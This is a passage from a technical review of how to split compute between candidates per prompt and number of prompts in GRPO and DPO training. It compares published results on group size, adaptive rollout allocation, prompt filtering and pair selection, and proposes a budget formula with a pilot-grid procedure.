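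Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for drawing more candidates per prompt. Because probabilities must add up to one, an update that raises the probability of the correct outputs in a sample can lower the probability of other correct outputs that the sample missed. An output with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of samples of 16 but only 0.6% of samples of 512. They tested no value between 16 and 512, so a much smaller increase might have worked just as well.

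### When two candidates are enough

*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) argues that GRPO needs only two candidates per prompt. With pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO pushes the policy toward the average correct answer and away from the average wrong one. More candidates make both averages less noisy but don't change what they estimate. With *n* = 2, a pair with one correct and one wrong answer gets weights of +1 and −1, and any other pair gets zero, so training is close to running DPO on newly sampled pairs.

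GRPO and DPO are also similar for larger groups. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that when GRPO has no limits on how far one update can go, its gradient is a weighted average over all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. DPO's gradient combines the same kind of pairs with different weights.

On hard problems, several groups of two candidates are almost as likely to produce a correct and a wrong answer to compare as one large group with the same number of rollouts. If the policy succeeds 10% of the time, a group of 16 has at least one of each in 81% of cases. A single group of two has one of each in only 18%, but eight such groups also use 16 rollouts, and the chance that at least one of them is mixed is 80%. The policy may also improve between those groups.

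In tests on five mathematics benchmarks, training with two candidates per prompt gave 98.1% of the average performance of training with 16, using an eighth of the rollouts and 21% of the training time. That percentage overstates how much of the improvement from training two candidates achieved, because it includes the accuracy the models had before training. On MATH-500, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 31.8% to 69.3% with two candidates and to 70.2% with 16, a nearly equal gain. On the harder AIME 2025, the model labelled DS-1.5B rose from 22.4% to 24.9% with two candidates, only 54% of the gain it made with 16, which took it to 27.0%.

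The main comparison used unequal budgets, so it shows that the extra rollouts added little, but not whether using them for more updates would have helped. Wu and colleagues also compared two candidates per prompt with 16 by training time, in a longer run on MATH. When they replaced pairs in which both candidates were correct or both were wrong with new pairs, two candidates reached higher accuracy than 16 in less time.

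These results are compatible with the rising frontier in *IsoCompute Playbook*. The runs with 16 candidates used 1.2 million rollouts, enough for only 73 updates with 512 candidates for each of 32 prompts. Neither study shows how two candidates would do on a very large budget, because Wu and colleagues tested groups of at most 16 and Cheng and colleagues tested groups of at least eight.

Other experiments suggest that groups of two or three have drawbacks. In *Search-E1* (2026), which trains a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching, reducing the group from five to three lowered the score by 0.9 points, because the three attempts often all succeeded or all failed. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) compared groups of two, four and eight and found that training fluctuated most with groups of two. A stronger penalty on KL divergence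 can reduce the fluctuation.

Some reported gains from larger groups come from comparisons that hold the number of updates fixed, so the larger groups also use more rollouts. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) reports accuracies on search tasks of 24.8% with one rollout, 32.4% with four, 34.2% with eight and 34.9% with 16. Going from eight to 16 doubled the rollouts and added 0.7 points, and twice as many updates with eight might have gained more. In classical reinforcement learning, without language models, *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) found that groups of eight generally beat groups of 16 to 128. One likely reason is that smaller groups allow more frequent updates.

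### What carries over to preference data

*IsoCompute Playbook* counts only sampling in its compute budget. In an online article about the study, Cheng and colleagues justify this by noting that reinforcement learning typically trains on every rollout, so training compute grows in proportion to sampling. In DPO, a larger *n* increases the compute for generation and scoring but not for training, so the number of rollouts is a poor measure of total compute.

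Cheng and colleagues ran one experiment that separates generation from training. They used 128 prompts per update. In one setting, they calculated each group's average reward from 256 candidates but trained on a random 64 of them. The compute column uses the earlier estimates of 2*PT* to generate a candidate and 6*PT* to train on it.

| Candidates generated | Candidates trained on | Compute per prompt | Held-out accuracy |
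|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 2,048*PT* | highest |
| 256 | 64, chosen at random | 896*PT* | about the same as with 64 |
| 64 | 64 | 512*PT* | lower than with 256 |

Generating more candidates helped only when the policy also trained on them. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a large *n* helps because it broadens exploration, not because it makes the average more accurate. But the setting that trained on the extra candidates used more than twice the compute of the one that didn't, and all of the additional compute went to training, which may explain part of the gain.

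DPO resembles the second setting because it discards most of the candidates it generates. However, it keeps the best and worst candidates instead of a random subset, and the PODS experiments showed that a deliberately chosen subset can do better. The result is still a reason not to assume that DPO would gain from 256 candidates because GRPO does.

The rewards also differ in how often they tie. Pass-or-fail rewards often do, and one of the main reasons to increase *n* is to avoid groups where all the candidates tie and so give no signal. A reward model's scores rarely tie, so even two candidates nearly always produce a signal, though it can be mostly noise. In a group of two, GRPO's weights are +1 and −1 whether the scores differ by six points or by 0.01, and DPO also ignores the size of the gap. Requiring a minimum score gap, as the LLM-jp team did, removes near-ties without increasing *n*.

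An answer key is also as reliable for the 512th candidate as for the first. With a reward model, a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad answer that scores highly, so the best *n* for preference data could stop rising sooner than with an answer key.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to a preference pipeline, because its rewards include grades from a judge that applies a rubric. As rollouts per prompt increased from 8 to 128, one task's score rose from 0.17 to 0.65 at 64 rollouts, then fell to 0.55. Another task's score rose from 0.53 to 0.63 at 32 rollouts, then barely changed. In practice, the judge's capacity limited how many rollouts the developers could use, which is hardly a constraint when a program checks mathematics answers.

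Update steps also differ in ordinary DPO, because extra steps in a single round reuse old candidates, while every update in *IsoCompute Playbook* used fresh ones. In DPO, the closest equivalent to Cheng and colleagues' choice is between more candidates per prompt and more prompts with fresh candidates. One prompt with 64 candidates takes 272*PT*, enough for seven prompts with five candidates each. None of these studies compared the two options on preference data.

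## Should every prompt get the same number of candidates?

On tasks with checkable answers, prompts usually should not all get the same number of candidates. Methods that skip prompts the policy always or never solves, or that move candidates from easy prompts to harder ones, can reach the same accuracy with as few as half the candidates. In the most direct test on preference data, however, careful selection did no better than picking pairs at random.

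### When every candidate scores the same

GRPO learns nothing from a prompt whose candidates all get the same reward, and DPO can't build a useful pair from them. If each candidate succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* candidates include both a success and a failure is

$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Knapsack RL*, use this formula to estimate how many candidates a prompt needs.

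| Success probability *p* | Chance of a mixed group, *n* = 8 | Average candidates until both outcomes appear | Candidates for a 90% chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 100 | 230 |
| 0.1 | 57.0% | 10 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 3 | 5 |

The formula is symmetric, so a prompt the policy solves 99% of the time is as unproductive as one it solves 1% of the time. Doubling *n* to 16 for every prompt helps little. At *p* = 0.01 the chance of a mixed group rises only to 15%, and at *p* = 0.5 it was already close to 100%.

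Li and colleagues measured the share of candidates that contributed to an update while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with eight candidates per prompt. The share never exceeded 60%. Early in training, all eight candidates failed in up to 95% of the groups. By update 1,000, only about 20% of candidates contributed, partly because the policy solved many of the prompts every time.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, generates candidates for extra prompts and discards the prompts whose candidates are all correct or all incorrect. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that DAPO still has to generate full answers for every prompt it discards.

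### Moving candidates between prompts

Knapsack RL keeps every prompt and the total number of candidates, but lets *n* vary, for example between 2 and 128. It chooses the values of *n* that give the highest total of

$$\left(1-p^n-(1-p)^n\right) \, p(1-p)^2$$

over the batch. The first factor is the chance of a mixed group. The second approximates how much an update would raise the success probability, and it peaks at *p* = 1/3. The method takes *p* from the previous pass over the data.

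The table applies this rule to four invented prompts that share 32 candidates, with a minimum of two each.

| *p* | Uniform *n* | Chance of a mixed group | Knapsack *n* | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 57% | 2 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 99% | 7 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 57% | 21 | 89% |
| 0.01 | 8 | 8% | 2 | 2% |

The total value rises by 12%, almost entirely because of the prompt with *p* = 0.1. The nearly hopeless prompt gets the minimum, since even 21 candidates would seldom include a correct one. When the policy reliably solves most prompts in a batch, more of the budget is free for hard ones. In Li and colleagues' runs, some hard prompts received 93 candidates. Average scores on mathematics benchmarks rose by 2 to 4 points. Matching that with a uniform *n* would have taken about twice the compute.

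*Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdaRoll-GRPO, which uses the results so far to decide which question gets the next candidate. It starts with no assumption about a question's difficulty and updates its estimate after every answer. In the paper's example, four questions share 16 candidates. Two questions produce both a right and a wrong answer within two attempts, so the other two get the remaining 12. Before training, the method computes the best next choice for every possible set of results and stores these choices in a table.

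| Model | MATH, uniform *n* | MATH, AdaRoll | GSM8K, uniform *n* | GSM8K, AdaRoll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.6% | 48.6% | 83.0% | 86.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 35.6% | 39.6% | 73.5% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.2% | 68.0% | 86.4% | 88.9% |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | 56.2% | 57.4% | 77.8% | 77.9% |

Both methods averaged eight candidates per question and dropped no questions, so these gains come from varying *n* alone. The gain averaged 4.2 points across 14 model-dataset pairs, and gains tended to be larger where difficulty varied more. The average may be slightly inflated, because the team compared six allocation objectives on the same test sets and kept the one that did best overall.

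AdaRoll-GRPO is also hard to scale. Its table grows so fast with the number of questions that the 8-billion-parameter run handled only four questions at a time. Choosing one candidate at a time also gives up much of the batching that makes generation efficient, so the same number of candidates may take more GPU time.

Knapsack RL gives easy prompts few candidates, while AdaRoll-GRPO's preferred objective often gives them extra ones in search of a wrong answer. Both papers report gains, so the exact rule may matter less than varying *n* across prompts.

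### Dropping prompts after a short trial

*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Pilot-Commit, which tests each prompt with a few candidates before generating more. The method draws three times as many prompts as an update needs. With *n* = 64, it generates 16 pilot candidates per prompt and keeps the prompts where 12.5% to 75% of the candidates succeed. It then generates 48 more for each of these prompts and trains on all 64. It sets aside prompts that are too hard until the next pass over the data, and permanently removes those with 16 correct answers from the dataset.

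An update on 128 prompts takes 12,288 candidates with Pilot-Commit, compared with 8,192 for GRPO and 24,576 for DAPO. Pilot-Commit can therefore use fewer candidates than GRPO overall only if it needs fewer updates. The table shows how many candidates GRPO needed, as a multiple of Pilot-Commit's total, to reach the same accuracy in mathematics.

| Model size | *n* = 64 or 128 | *n* = 16 |
|---|---|---|
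| 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 billion | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 8 billion | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 14 billion | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The method saves less at *n* = 16 because the pilot then uses half of each prompt's candidates. The figure of 1.9 uses Pilot-Commit's own peak accuracy as the target. In that run, Pilot-Commit needed about 175 updates and GRPO about 500. At the measured time per update on 64 H200 GPUs, that is roughly 15 hours for Pilot-Commit and 34 for GRPO. The saving in time is larger than the saving in candidates because fewer updates also mean less training.

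Every prompt that Pilot-Commit trains on has the same number of candidates, so its gains come from dropping prompts. Permanently removing solved prompts cut the candidates per update by 23% and left peak accuracy unchanged. Changing or removing the upper limit of 75% made little difference to final accuracy. The lower limit mattered slightly more, and 12.5% worked better than 37.5% or no limit.

*Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (Zong, Wang and Jiang, 2026) spreads one budget over the whole run. In each pass, a prompt gets the maximum number of candidates if its estimated value exceeds a threshold that changes during the run, and none otherwise. The threshold rises when the run is using its budget too fast. On four models, average accuracy was 1.5 to 6.0 points higher than with GRPO.

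### Measuring difficulty once, before training

*sGPO* (Sudalairaj, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) has the starting policy answer every prompt eight times. It drops prompts with a success rate *p* above 75% and keeps a tenth of those with no success. The rest get about 1/*p* candidates, rounded to two, four or eight, so that each prompt's candidates include roughly one success on average. Training runs from easy prompts to hard ones.

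For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this profiling took 1.6 exaFLOPs (1 exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations) and training took 7.3. DAPO with eight candidates for every prompt took 22.3, or 2.5 times the total of 8.9. The five competition scores average 13.8% for sGPO and 12.9% for DAPO. (The paper prints 15.8% and 14.9%, which don't match its individual scores.)

Most of the saving comes from dropping prompts, which reduced the training set from 14,116 to 7,525. Sudalairaj and colleagues attribute 69% of the reduction in training compute to this filter and 31% to smaller groups. In their ablation, which removes one component after another, varying *n* accounts for an even smaller share.

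| Version | Compute, exaFLOPs | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full sGPO | 8.9 | 31.0% |
| Prompts in random order | 8.9 | 29.6% |
| Random order and eight candidates for every prompt | 10.7 | 27.5% |
| No filter either (DAPO) | 22.3 | 29.8% |

Going back to a uniform *n* added 1.8 exaFLOPs, and going back to the full set of prompts added another 11.6. The filter with a uniform *n* scored below DAPO but used less than half the compute, so this doesn't show that filtering lowers scores at equal compute. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so differences of two or three points could be chance.

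The saving is smaller in GPU time than in operations. Sudalairaj and colleagues count 2*P* operations for each profiling token and 12*P* for each training token, which covers generation and the update. If an operation takes eight times as long during generation, as assumed earlier, a training token takes only about 1.5 times as long as a profiling token. The overall saving then falls from 2.5-fold to about 1.6-fold.

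In the same tests, Knapsack RL cut compute by 10% compared with DAPO and scored 13.1% on average, a much weaker result than Li and colleagues reported. Together, these experiments suggest that dropping prompts saves more compute, while varying *n* can raise accuracy without more candidates.

### Random pairs are hard to beat in online DPO

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, discussed earlier, Oh and colleagues compared random pairs with pairs chosen for policy uncertainty and a wide gap in implicit reward. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B with online DPO on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The scorers ranged from DeBERTa, a weak reward model, to GPT-5, and included Skywork, a stronger reward model, and Beaver, which specializes in safety. In each run, the same scorer labeled the training pairs and compared the trained policy with its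 starting point.

Random pairs gave a higher average win rate in 17 of 27 settings, including all six with a GPT-5 judge.

| Task | Policy | Judge | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
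| General instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

In the table's three harmlessness runs, selection scored 0.2 to 1.1 points higher on general benchmarks, a small gain for training cycles 20 times as long.

Oh and colleagues suggest that the current policy's answers are informative enough that a random sample covers what the policy needs to learn. They also argue that training mostly needs to change a well-pretrained model's style, which doesn't require carefully chosen examples.

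The selection rule may partly explain this result. A large gap in implicit reward means the policy already strongly favors one answer. If the judge agrees, DPO gives the pair little weight. The study tested only this rule and gave every prompt the same number of candidates, so it is evidence against active selection but not against varying *n*.

### Why preference rewards may behave differently

With pass-or-fail rewards, a method can identify prompts that contribute nothing because all their candidates get the same reward, and these can make up more than half the batch. A reward model rarely gives candidates the same score, so a preference pipeline has no comparable group of prompts that it can clearly drop.

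Part of the variation in scores is also scoring error, so a wide spread doesn't necessarily mean that the candidates differ much in quality. Suppose that quality and scoring error both have a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt, while on another the standard deviations are 0.5 for quality and 1.5 for error. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.41 on the first prompt and 1.58 on the second. A rule that favors a wide spread would pick the second prompt, even though quality accounts for only a tenth of its score variance, compared with half on the first.

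Agreement among candidates is a poor substitute for an answer key. Sudalairaj and colleagues estimated difficulty from how often the policy gave the same final answer. Because the policy often repeated the same mistake, 70% of the prompts this method assigned to groups of eight had no correct candidates. They consider sGPO hard to apply to human preferences. Kim and colleagues call noisy rewards, such as those from learned reward models, the most immediate open problem for Pilot-Commit.

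A preference pipeline with a minimum score could still try a simple version of the idea, which none of these studies tested. It could generate four candidates per prompt, then four more only if none of the first four meets the minimum. If half of all candidates meet it, this takes an average of 4.25 candidates per prompt instead of 8. If one in ten does, it takes 6.6. In both cases, as many prompts get an acceptable answer as if every prompt had eight candidates, but many chosen answers would be the best of four instead of the best of eight.

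### The risk of training only on middling prompts

Estimates of a problem's difficulty are often wrong when they are based on only a few candidates. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, studied which of 1,023 MATH problems a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved at most 10% of the time. With 8 to 16 candidates per problem, two independent estimates of this set overlapped by only 63% to 73%. They project that 90% overlap would require 242 candidates per problem. Of 218 problems that had earned no reward in training, the model later solved 116 at least once in 128 attempts.

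Such errors do more harm in sGPO than in Pilot-Commit. At *p* = 0.1, eight profiling candidates all fail 43% of the time, and sGPO then keeps only a tenth of the affected prompts. Pilot-Commit with 16 pilots would skip the same prompt 51% of the time, but it tests the prompt again on the next pass. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) predicts difficulty before generating any candidates, so it needs no pilot. However, Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026) note in *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* that such predictions are unreliable when the policy changes quickly or has seen each prompt only a few times.

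*Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that choosing prompts by difficulty alters the training objective, so even accurate filtering changes what the policy learns. Mao and colleagues warn that favoring prompts of medium difficulty can exclude the hardest ones, which a model needs to extend what it can solve. In sGPO, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 28.3% with none of the unsolved prompts, 31.0% with 10% of them and 29.2% with 30%.

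Filtering out easy prompts can also hurt accuracy. After one pass, Sudalairaj and colleagues measured difficulty again and rebuilt the training set. The share of prompts counted as too easy had grown from 9% to 34%, so the new set consisted mostly of hard prompts. Training on it lowered accuracy to about 25%, whereas a second pass with the original difficulty assignments raised it to about 32%.

Prompts whose candidates all receive the same reward can still be useful if the loss includes a KL penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained on 190 problems that a model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. The reward signal vanished, and the penalty dominated the updates. Dropping such prompts removes their KL penalty, which restrains the policy.

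Mao and colleagues sample prompts uniformly rather than by difficulty. When all the candidates in a group get the same result, the method replaces that group with a useful one from a recent update. This requires no extra generation but makes some of the data slightly stale. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) instead gives more candidates to the prompts that matter most for a chosen target distribution and fewer to those that repeatedly give no signal.

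A filter that selects prompts by the score gap between their answers could remove safety prompts that the policy already handles well, because its answers to them all score alike. The remaining data might then do little to preserve that behavior. Keeping a random share of the removed prompts wouldn't help DPO if their answers are equally good, so the developer should also test the policy on those prompts after training.

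## How can the best split be estimated for a given pipeline?

A developer can estimate the best split by timing each stage on a small sample, then comparing pilot runs that use the same total compute but have fewer candidates per prompt and more prompts, or the reverse. The formula below helps to choose which values to try. No published law covers this whole choice for preference data, so the formula is an original calculation, and some published results contradict it.

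### A budget formula

Let *c* be the cost of generating and scoring one candidate. Let *t* be the cost of training on one pair, plus anything else paid once per prompt, such as obtaining the prompt. With *n* candidates per prompt and one pair from each prompt, a budget *B* buys *m* pairs:

$$m = \frac{B}{nc + t}$$

The formula assumes that the gain from training is proportional to

$$m^a \, h(n)$$

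Here *h*(*n*) is the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores among *n* candidates. For normally distributed scores, this is twice the expected best score given earlier, or 2.33 standard deviations at *n* = 5. The exponent *a*, which is at most 1, describes how quickly extra prompts lose value. Doubling the number of prompts doubles the gain if *a* is 1 and raises it by 41% if *a* is 0.5.

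Substituting for *m* and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln(\text{gain}) = \text{constant} + a \ln B - a \ln(nc + t) + \ln h(n)$$

Only the last two terms depend on *n*. Their slopes cancel, and the gain peaks, when

$$\frac{h'(n)}{h(n)} = \frac{ac}{nc + t}$$

The left side is the proportion by which one more candidate widens the score gap. The right side is the proportion by which it increases the compute per prompt, multiplied by *a*. Adding candidates is worthwhile as long as the left side is larger.

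A candidate takes 4*PT* FLOPs and one epoch of DPO takes 16*PT* FLOPs per pair, so *t*/*c* is 4. When *a* is 1, a fifth candidate is just worth adding, because it widens the gap by 13.0% and raises compute per prompt by 12.5%. A sixth widens the gap by 9.0% and raises compute by 11.1%, so the best *n* is 5. When *a* is 0.5, the increase in compute counts half as much, and the best *n* is 9.

Measuring compute in GPU time rather than operations favors fewer candidates. If an operation takes five times as long in generation as in training, *t*/*c* falls to 1.33 and the best *n* for *a* = 1 is 3. The best *n* is also 3 with the eightfold difference assumed in the earlier cost table.

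| Situation | *t*/*c* | Best *n*, *a* = 1 | Best *n*, *a* = 0.5 | Best *n*, *a* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation five times slower per operation | 1.33 | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| All operations cost the same | 4 | 5 | 9 | 26 |
| The same, with ten training runs sharing the pairs | 31 | 13 | 25 | about 60 |

The best split depends heavily on *a*, which is hard to measure, but moderate errors in the split lose little of the gain. With *t*/*c* = 4 and *a* = 0.5, five candidates give 94% of the maximum gain and 20 give 93%, but 200 give only 47%.

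If the developer has no more prompts, *m* can't grow, and in this formula the rest of the budget can only go to more candidates. *n* should then rise until the scorer or the rule for choosing pairs fails. Even a small budget can use up the prompts. In the hypothetical DPO round, three candidates for each of the 60,000 prompts take only about 12 GPU-hours. A developer with 100 GPU-hours could generate 32 candidates per prompt, but might do better to look for more prompts.

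### Pricing a better scorer

If scoring errors are independent, the true gap is proportional to the correlation between score and quality at every *n*, so a noisy scorer lowers the gain but doesn't change the best *n*.

The formula can therefore be used to calculate how much extra compute a more accurate scorer justifies. In the earlier example, halving the scorer's error raised the correlation from 0.71 to 0.89, which increases the gain by 26%. At *a* = 1, this is worthwhile if it raises the compute per prompt by less than 26%. At *a* = 0.5, the limit is 60%, because using the extra compute for more prompts would add less to the gain. If compute is counted in FLOPs and each prompt has five candidates, the developer could justify a reward model about twice the size of the policy at *a* = 1 and about three times at *a* = 0.5.

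The rule for choosing the rejected answer can also change the best *n*. Using an average answer instead of the worst one halves the gap at every *n*, which leaves the best *n* unchanged. Under the worst-of-five rule, the gap grows more slowly with *n*, so with *t*/*c* = 4 and *a* = 0.5, the best *n* falls from 9 to 5.

### Testing the formula against DPO results

Xiao and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and varied *n*, which tests *h*(*n*) alone. The table compares the predicted gain over the untrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the measured gain in length-controlled win rate, both relative to the gain at *n* = 5.

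| *n* | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.61 | 1.08 |
| 60 | 1.99 | 0.90 |
| 400 | 2.55 | 0.85 |

The formula roughly predicts the early rise but not the later decline. It assumes a wider gap is always better, so it leaves out overfitting to extreme pairs and answers that exploit the scorer. Its prediction of the early rise also doesn't hold for every model. For the fine-tuned Mistral, two candidates already gave 90% of the gain from five.

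The formula also leaves out KL divergence and staleness. Both increase with the number of pairs in a round, which would probably appear as a lower *a*.

Using the measured gains instead of the theoretical *h*(*n*) makes the choice much clearer. With *t*/*c* = 4, five candidates then beat 20 unless *a* is below 0.075, which would mean that doubling the number of prompts increases the gain by less than about 5%. Measuring the curve is more useful here than estimating *a* precisely.

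### What published results suggest about extra prompts

Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, compared more prompts with more answers per prompt for a fixed number of labels. Some of the answers came from an existing preference dataset and others from two outside models. A reward model ranked them, and a separate reward model scored the trained policies. These are the results for a method that trains on the whole ranking:

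| Answers per prompt | Prompts | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24,000 | 53.78 | 55.16 |
| 3 | 16,000 | 54.67 | 55.89 |
| 4 | 12,000 | 55.30 | 57.50 |

Four answers per prompt also won when there were an eighth as many labels, and when supervised training used only the top answer. Since the budget here counts only labels, *t* is zero, and the formula predicts this ordering whenever *a* is below 0.68. For LLaMA-7B, *a* may have been close to zero by this point, because doubling the prompts to 24,000, with four answers each, left the score at 57.26.

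The closest published test of a compute split is *ALMA* (Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues, 2024). The Meta team started with the Llama 3 8B base model and 9,000 human-labeled examples, and trained the policy on the best of *n* answers to synthetic prompts. The team's own Llama-based judge picked the answers, and a separate reward model graded the result. The three splits below generate the same number of candidates.

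| Candidates per prompt | Prompts | Score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 7.80 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 50,000 | 7.89 | 0.11 |
| 400 | 25,000 | 7.88 | 0.10 |

The budget leaves out training, which adds only about 1% to the FLOPs per epoch at these values of *n*. The formula puts the peak at 200 candidates only if *a* is between 0.11 and 0.13. With *a* in that range, it predicts almost identical gains from all three splits, but the actual gain with 100 candidates was only a fifth of the gain with 200.

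The team's choice of prompts mattered as much as the split. Taking one prompt from each of 50,000 clusters gave the score of 7.89, while 50,000 random prompts gave 7.79. So *a* depends on the prompts as well as the policy. Near-duplicate prompts lower it, so a developer can raise it by choosing more varied ones.

Yasunaga and colleagues also compared ways of dividing a fixed budget between candidates and rounds. Their final recipe, 200 candidates per prompt over ten rounds, scored 8.34, and two other divisions scored 8.17 and 8.13. When they tried DPO, pairing the best answer with a random one worked better than pairing it with the worst, which agrees with Xiao and colleagues' results at large *n*.

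### Fitted laws and a published allocation rule

The √(ln *M*) law from Aouad and colleagues comes from preference data, but *M* counts the comparisons used to train the reward model, not the pairs used to train the policy. For the smallest reward model, √(ln *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, compared with 80.3% for √*M*. As *M* grows from 600 to 300,000, √(ln *M*) rises by only 40%, about as much as a power law with an exponent of 0.05.

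Using 0.05 for *a* would be a mistake because the formula would then recommend more than 10,000 candidates per prompt, which makes sense only with a nearly perfect scorer. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training to future work, so there is still no equivalent law for DPO pairs.

In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) fitted a law to supervised training on mathematics and code. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on seven datasets of DeepSeek-R1's answers, ranging from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples. Average accuracy rose linearly with the logarithms of the number of prompts (coefficient 4.8) and the number of answers per prompt (coefficient 2.6). The fit explained 98.9% of the variation, but a high figure is easier to reach with three fitted numbers and only seven data points.

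Liu and colleagues standardized both variables first, so each coefficient gives the effect of a typical difference between their datasets. The coefficients therefore don't show that doubling the prompts is worth almost twice as much as doubling the answers. Extra answers were still valuable once prompts became hard to find. The last dataset had about the same prompts as the one before and nearly twice as many answers for each, and accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 41.3% to 49.3%. But all those answers went into training, whereas DPO would have discarded most of them.

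A published allocation rule uses almost the same cost constraint as the budget formula but gives much smaller groups. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, separate the cost of processing a prompt once from the cost of generating each answer. Their best number of answers per prompt is

$$n = \max\left\{1, \left(\frac{c_{\text{prompt}}}{c_{\text{answer}}}\right)^{2/3}\right\}$$

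In most pipelines, the rule gives one answer per prompt, which isn't enough to form a pair. It would give five only if processing the prompt took 11 times as much compute as generating an answer.

Tang and colleagues minimize a bound on the error in estimating a policy's average reward. Extra answers reduce the noise in that estimate, but their calculation doesn't include the benefit of selecting the best one. Their rule is instead useful for testing a trained policy, when a developer should usually generate one answer to each of many prompts rather than several answers to a few.

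### Timing the stages

The first step is to measure *c* and *t* in GPU-seconds, using the same software and answer lengths as the real run. FLOP counts are a weak substitute. Bansal and colleagues note that their compute-matched sampling ratio doesn't account for hardware, which can change the ratio.

The developer can estimate *c* by timing generation and scoring at two values of *n* and calculating the extra time per added candidate. Extending a line through the two timings back to zero candidates gives the remaining time, such as the time to process the prompt, which belongs in *t*. The developer should subtract start-up time from the budget, since it doesn't grow with the number of prompts.

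A whole project can use far more compute than a simple estimate suggests. At the speeds assumed earlier, generating and scoring ALMA's 100 million candidates would take about 5,000 GPU-hours. The full pipeline ran on 512 H100s for about five days, or roughly 61,000 GPU-hours, which includes writing 100 million synthetic prompts and retraining from the base model in every round.

### Running a grid at equal cost

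The next step is a small grid in which every cell uses the same amount of compute. The table assumes 3 GPU-hours per cell and, as in the earlier example, 0.18 GPU-seconds per candidate and 0.16 per trained pair. The last three columns give the gain the formula predicts as a share of the best cell's gain.

| *n* | Prompts | *a* = 1 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,500 | 99% | 69% | 50% |
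| 5 | 10,060 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| 10 | 5,440 | 72% | 97% | 97% |
| 20 | 2,830 | 45% | 85% | 100% |

Holding the number of updates fixed instead would favor large groups. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) used that design, so its setting with 16 answers per prompt took 16 times as much sampling as its setting with one.

The cells can share candidates if the datasets are nested, as in Song and colleagues' work, so that larger ones contain the smaller ones. Nesting them, with random subsets drawn before scoring, cuts the total from 12 GPU-hours to about 8. Trying three learning rates in every cell brings it back to about 12, but the extra compute is worthwhile because the training runs differ greatly in length. At Xiao and colleagues' batch size of 128 pairs, the smallest cell gets only 22 updates and the largest gets 160. With one shared learning rate, the smallest cell could perform worse simply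 because its training stopped too soon.

The pilot prompts should be a random sample of the real ones. Cheng and colleagues found that, on mathematics, the range of budgets over which a small *n* was best depended on the mix of easy and hard problems.

Estimating *a* takes one more run, with the same *n* and fewer prompts. If *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the gains over the untrained policy with *m*₁ and *m*₂ pairs, then

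$$a = \frac{\ln(G_2/G_1)}{\ln(m_2/m_1)}$$

Suppose training on 2,500 prompts gives a gain of 8 points and training on 10,000 gives 14, so *a* is 0.40. If the smaller gain were really 6 or 10 points, about one standard error away on an 805-instruction benchmark, *a* would be 0.61 or 0.24. A pilot like this can rule out bad splits, but it can't determine the best *n* exactly.

### Checking the winner and refitting

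Before training, a developer can look for the number of candidates per prompt (*n*) beyond which the scorer's picks stop improving. Yasunaga and colleagues had their judge pick the best of up to 400 answers, then graded the picks with a separate reward model. The grades were still rising at 200, which supported their choice of *n*. If the grades had peaked at 20, that would have been a reason to generate only 20. Passing this test doesn't guarantee that DPO will benefit from more candidates. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the top answers kept scoring higher on two reward models, but training on pairs of the best and worst answers gave poorer results.

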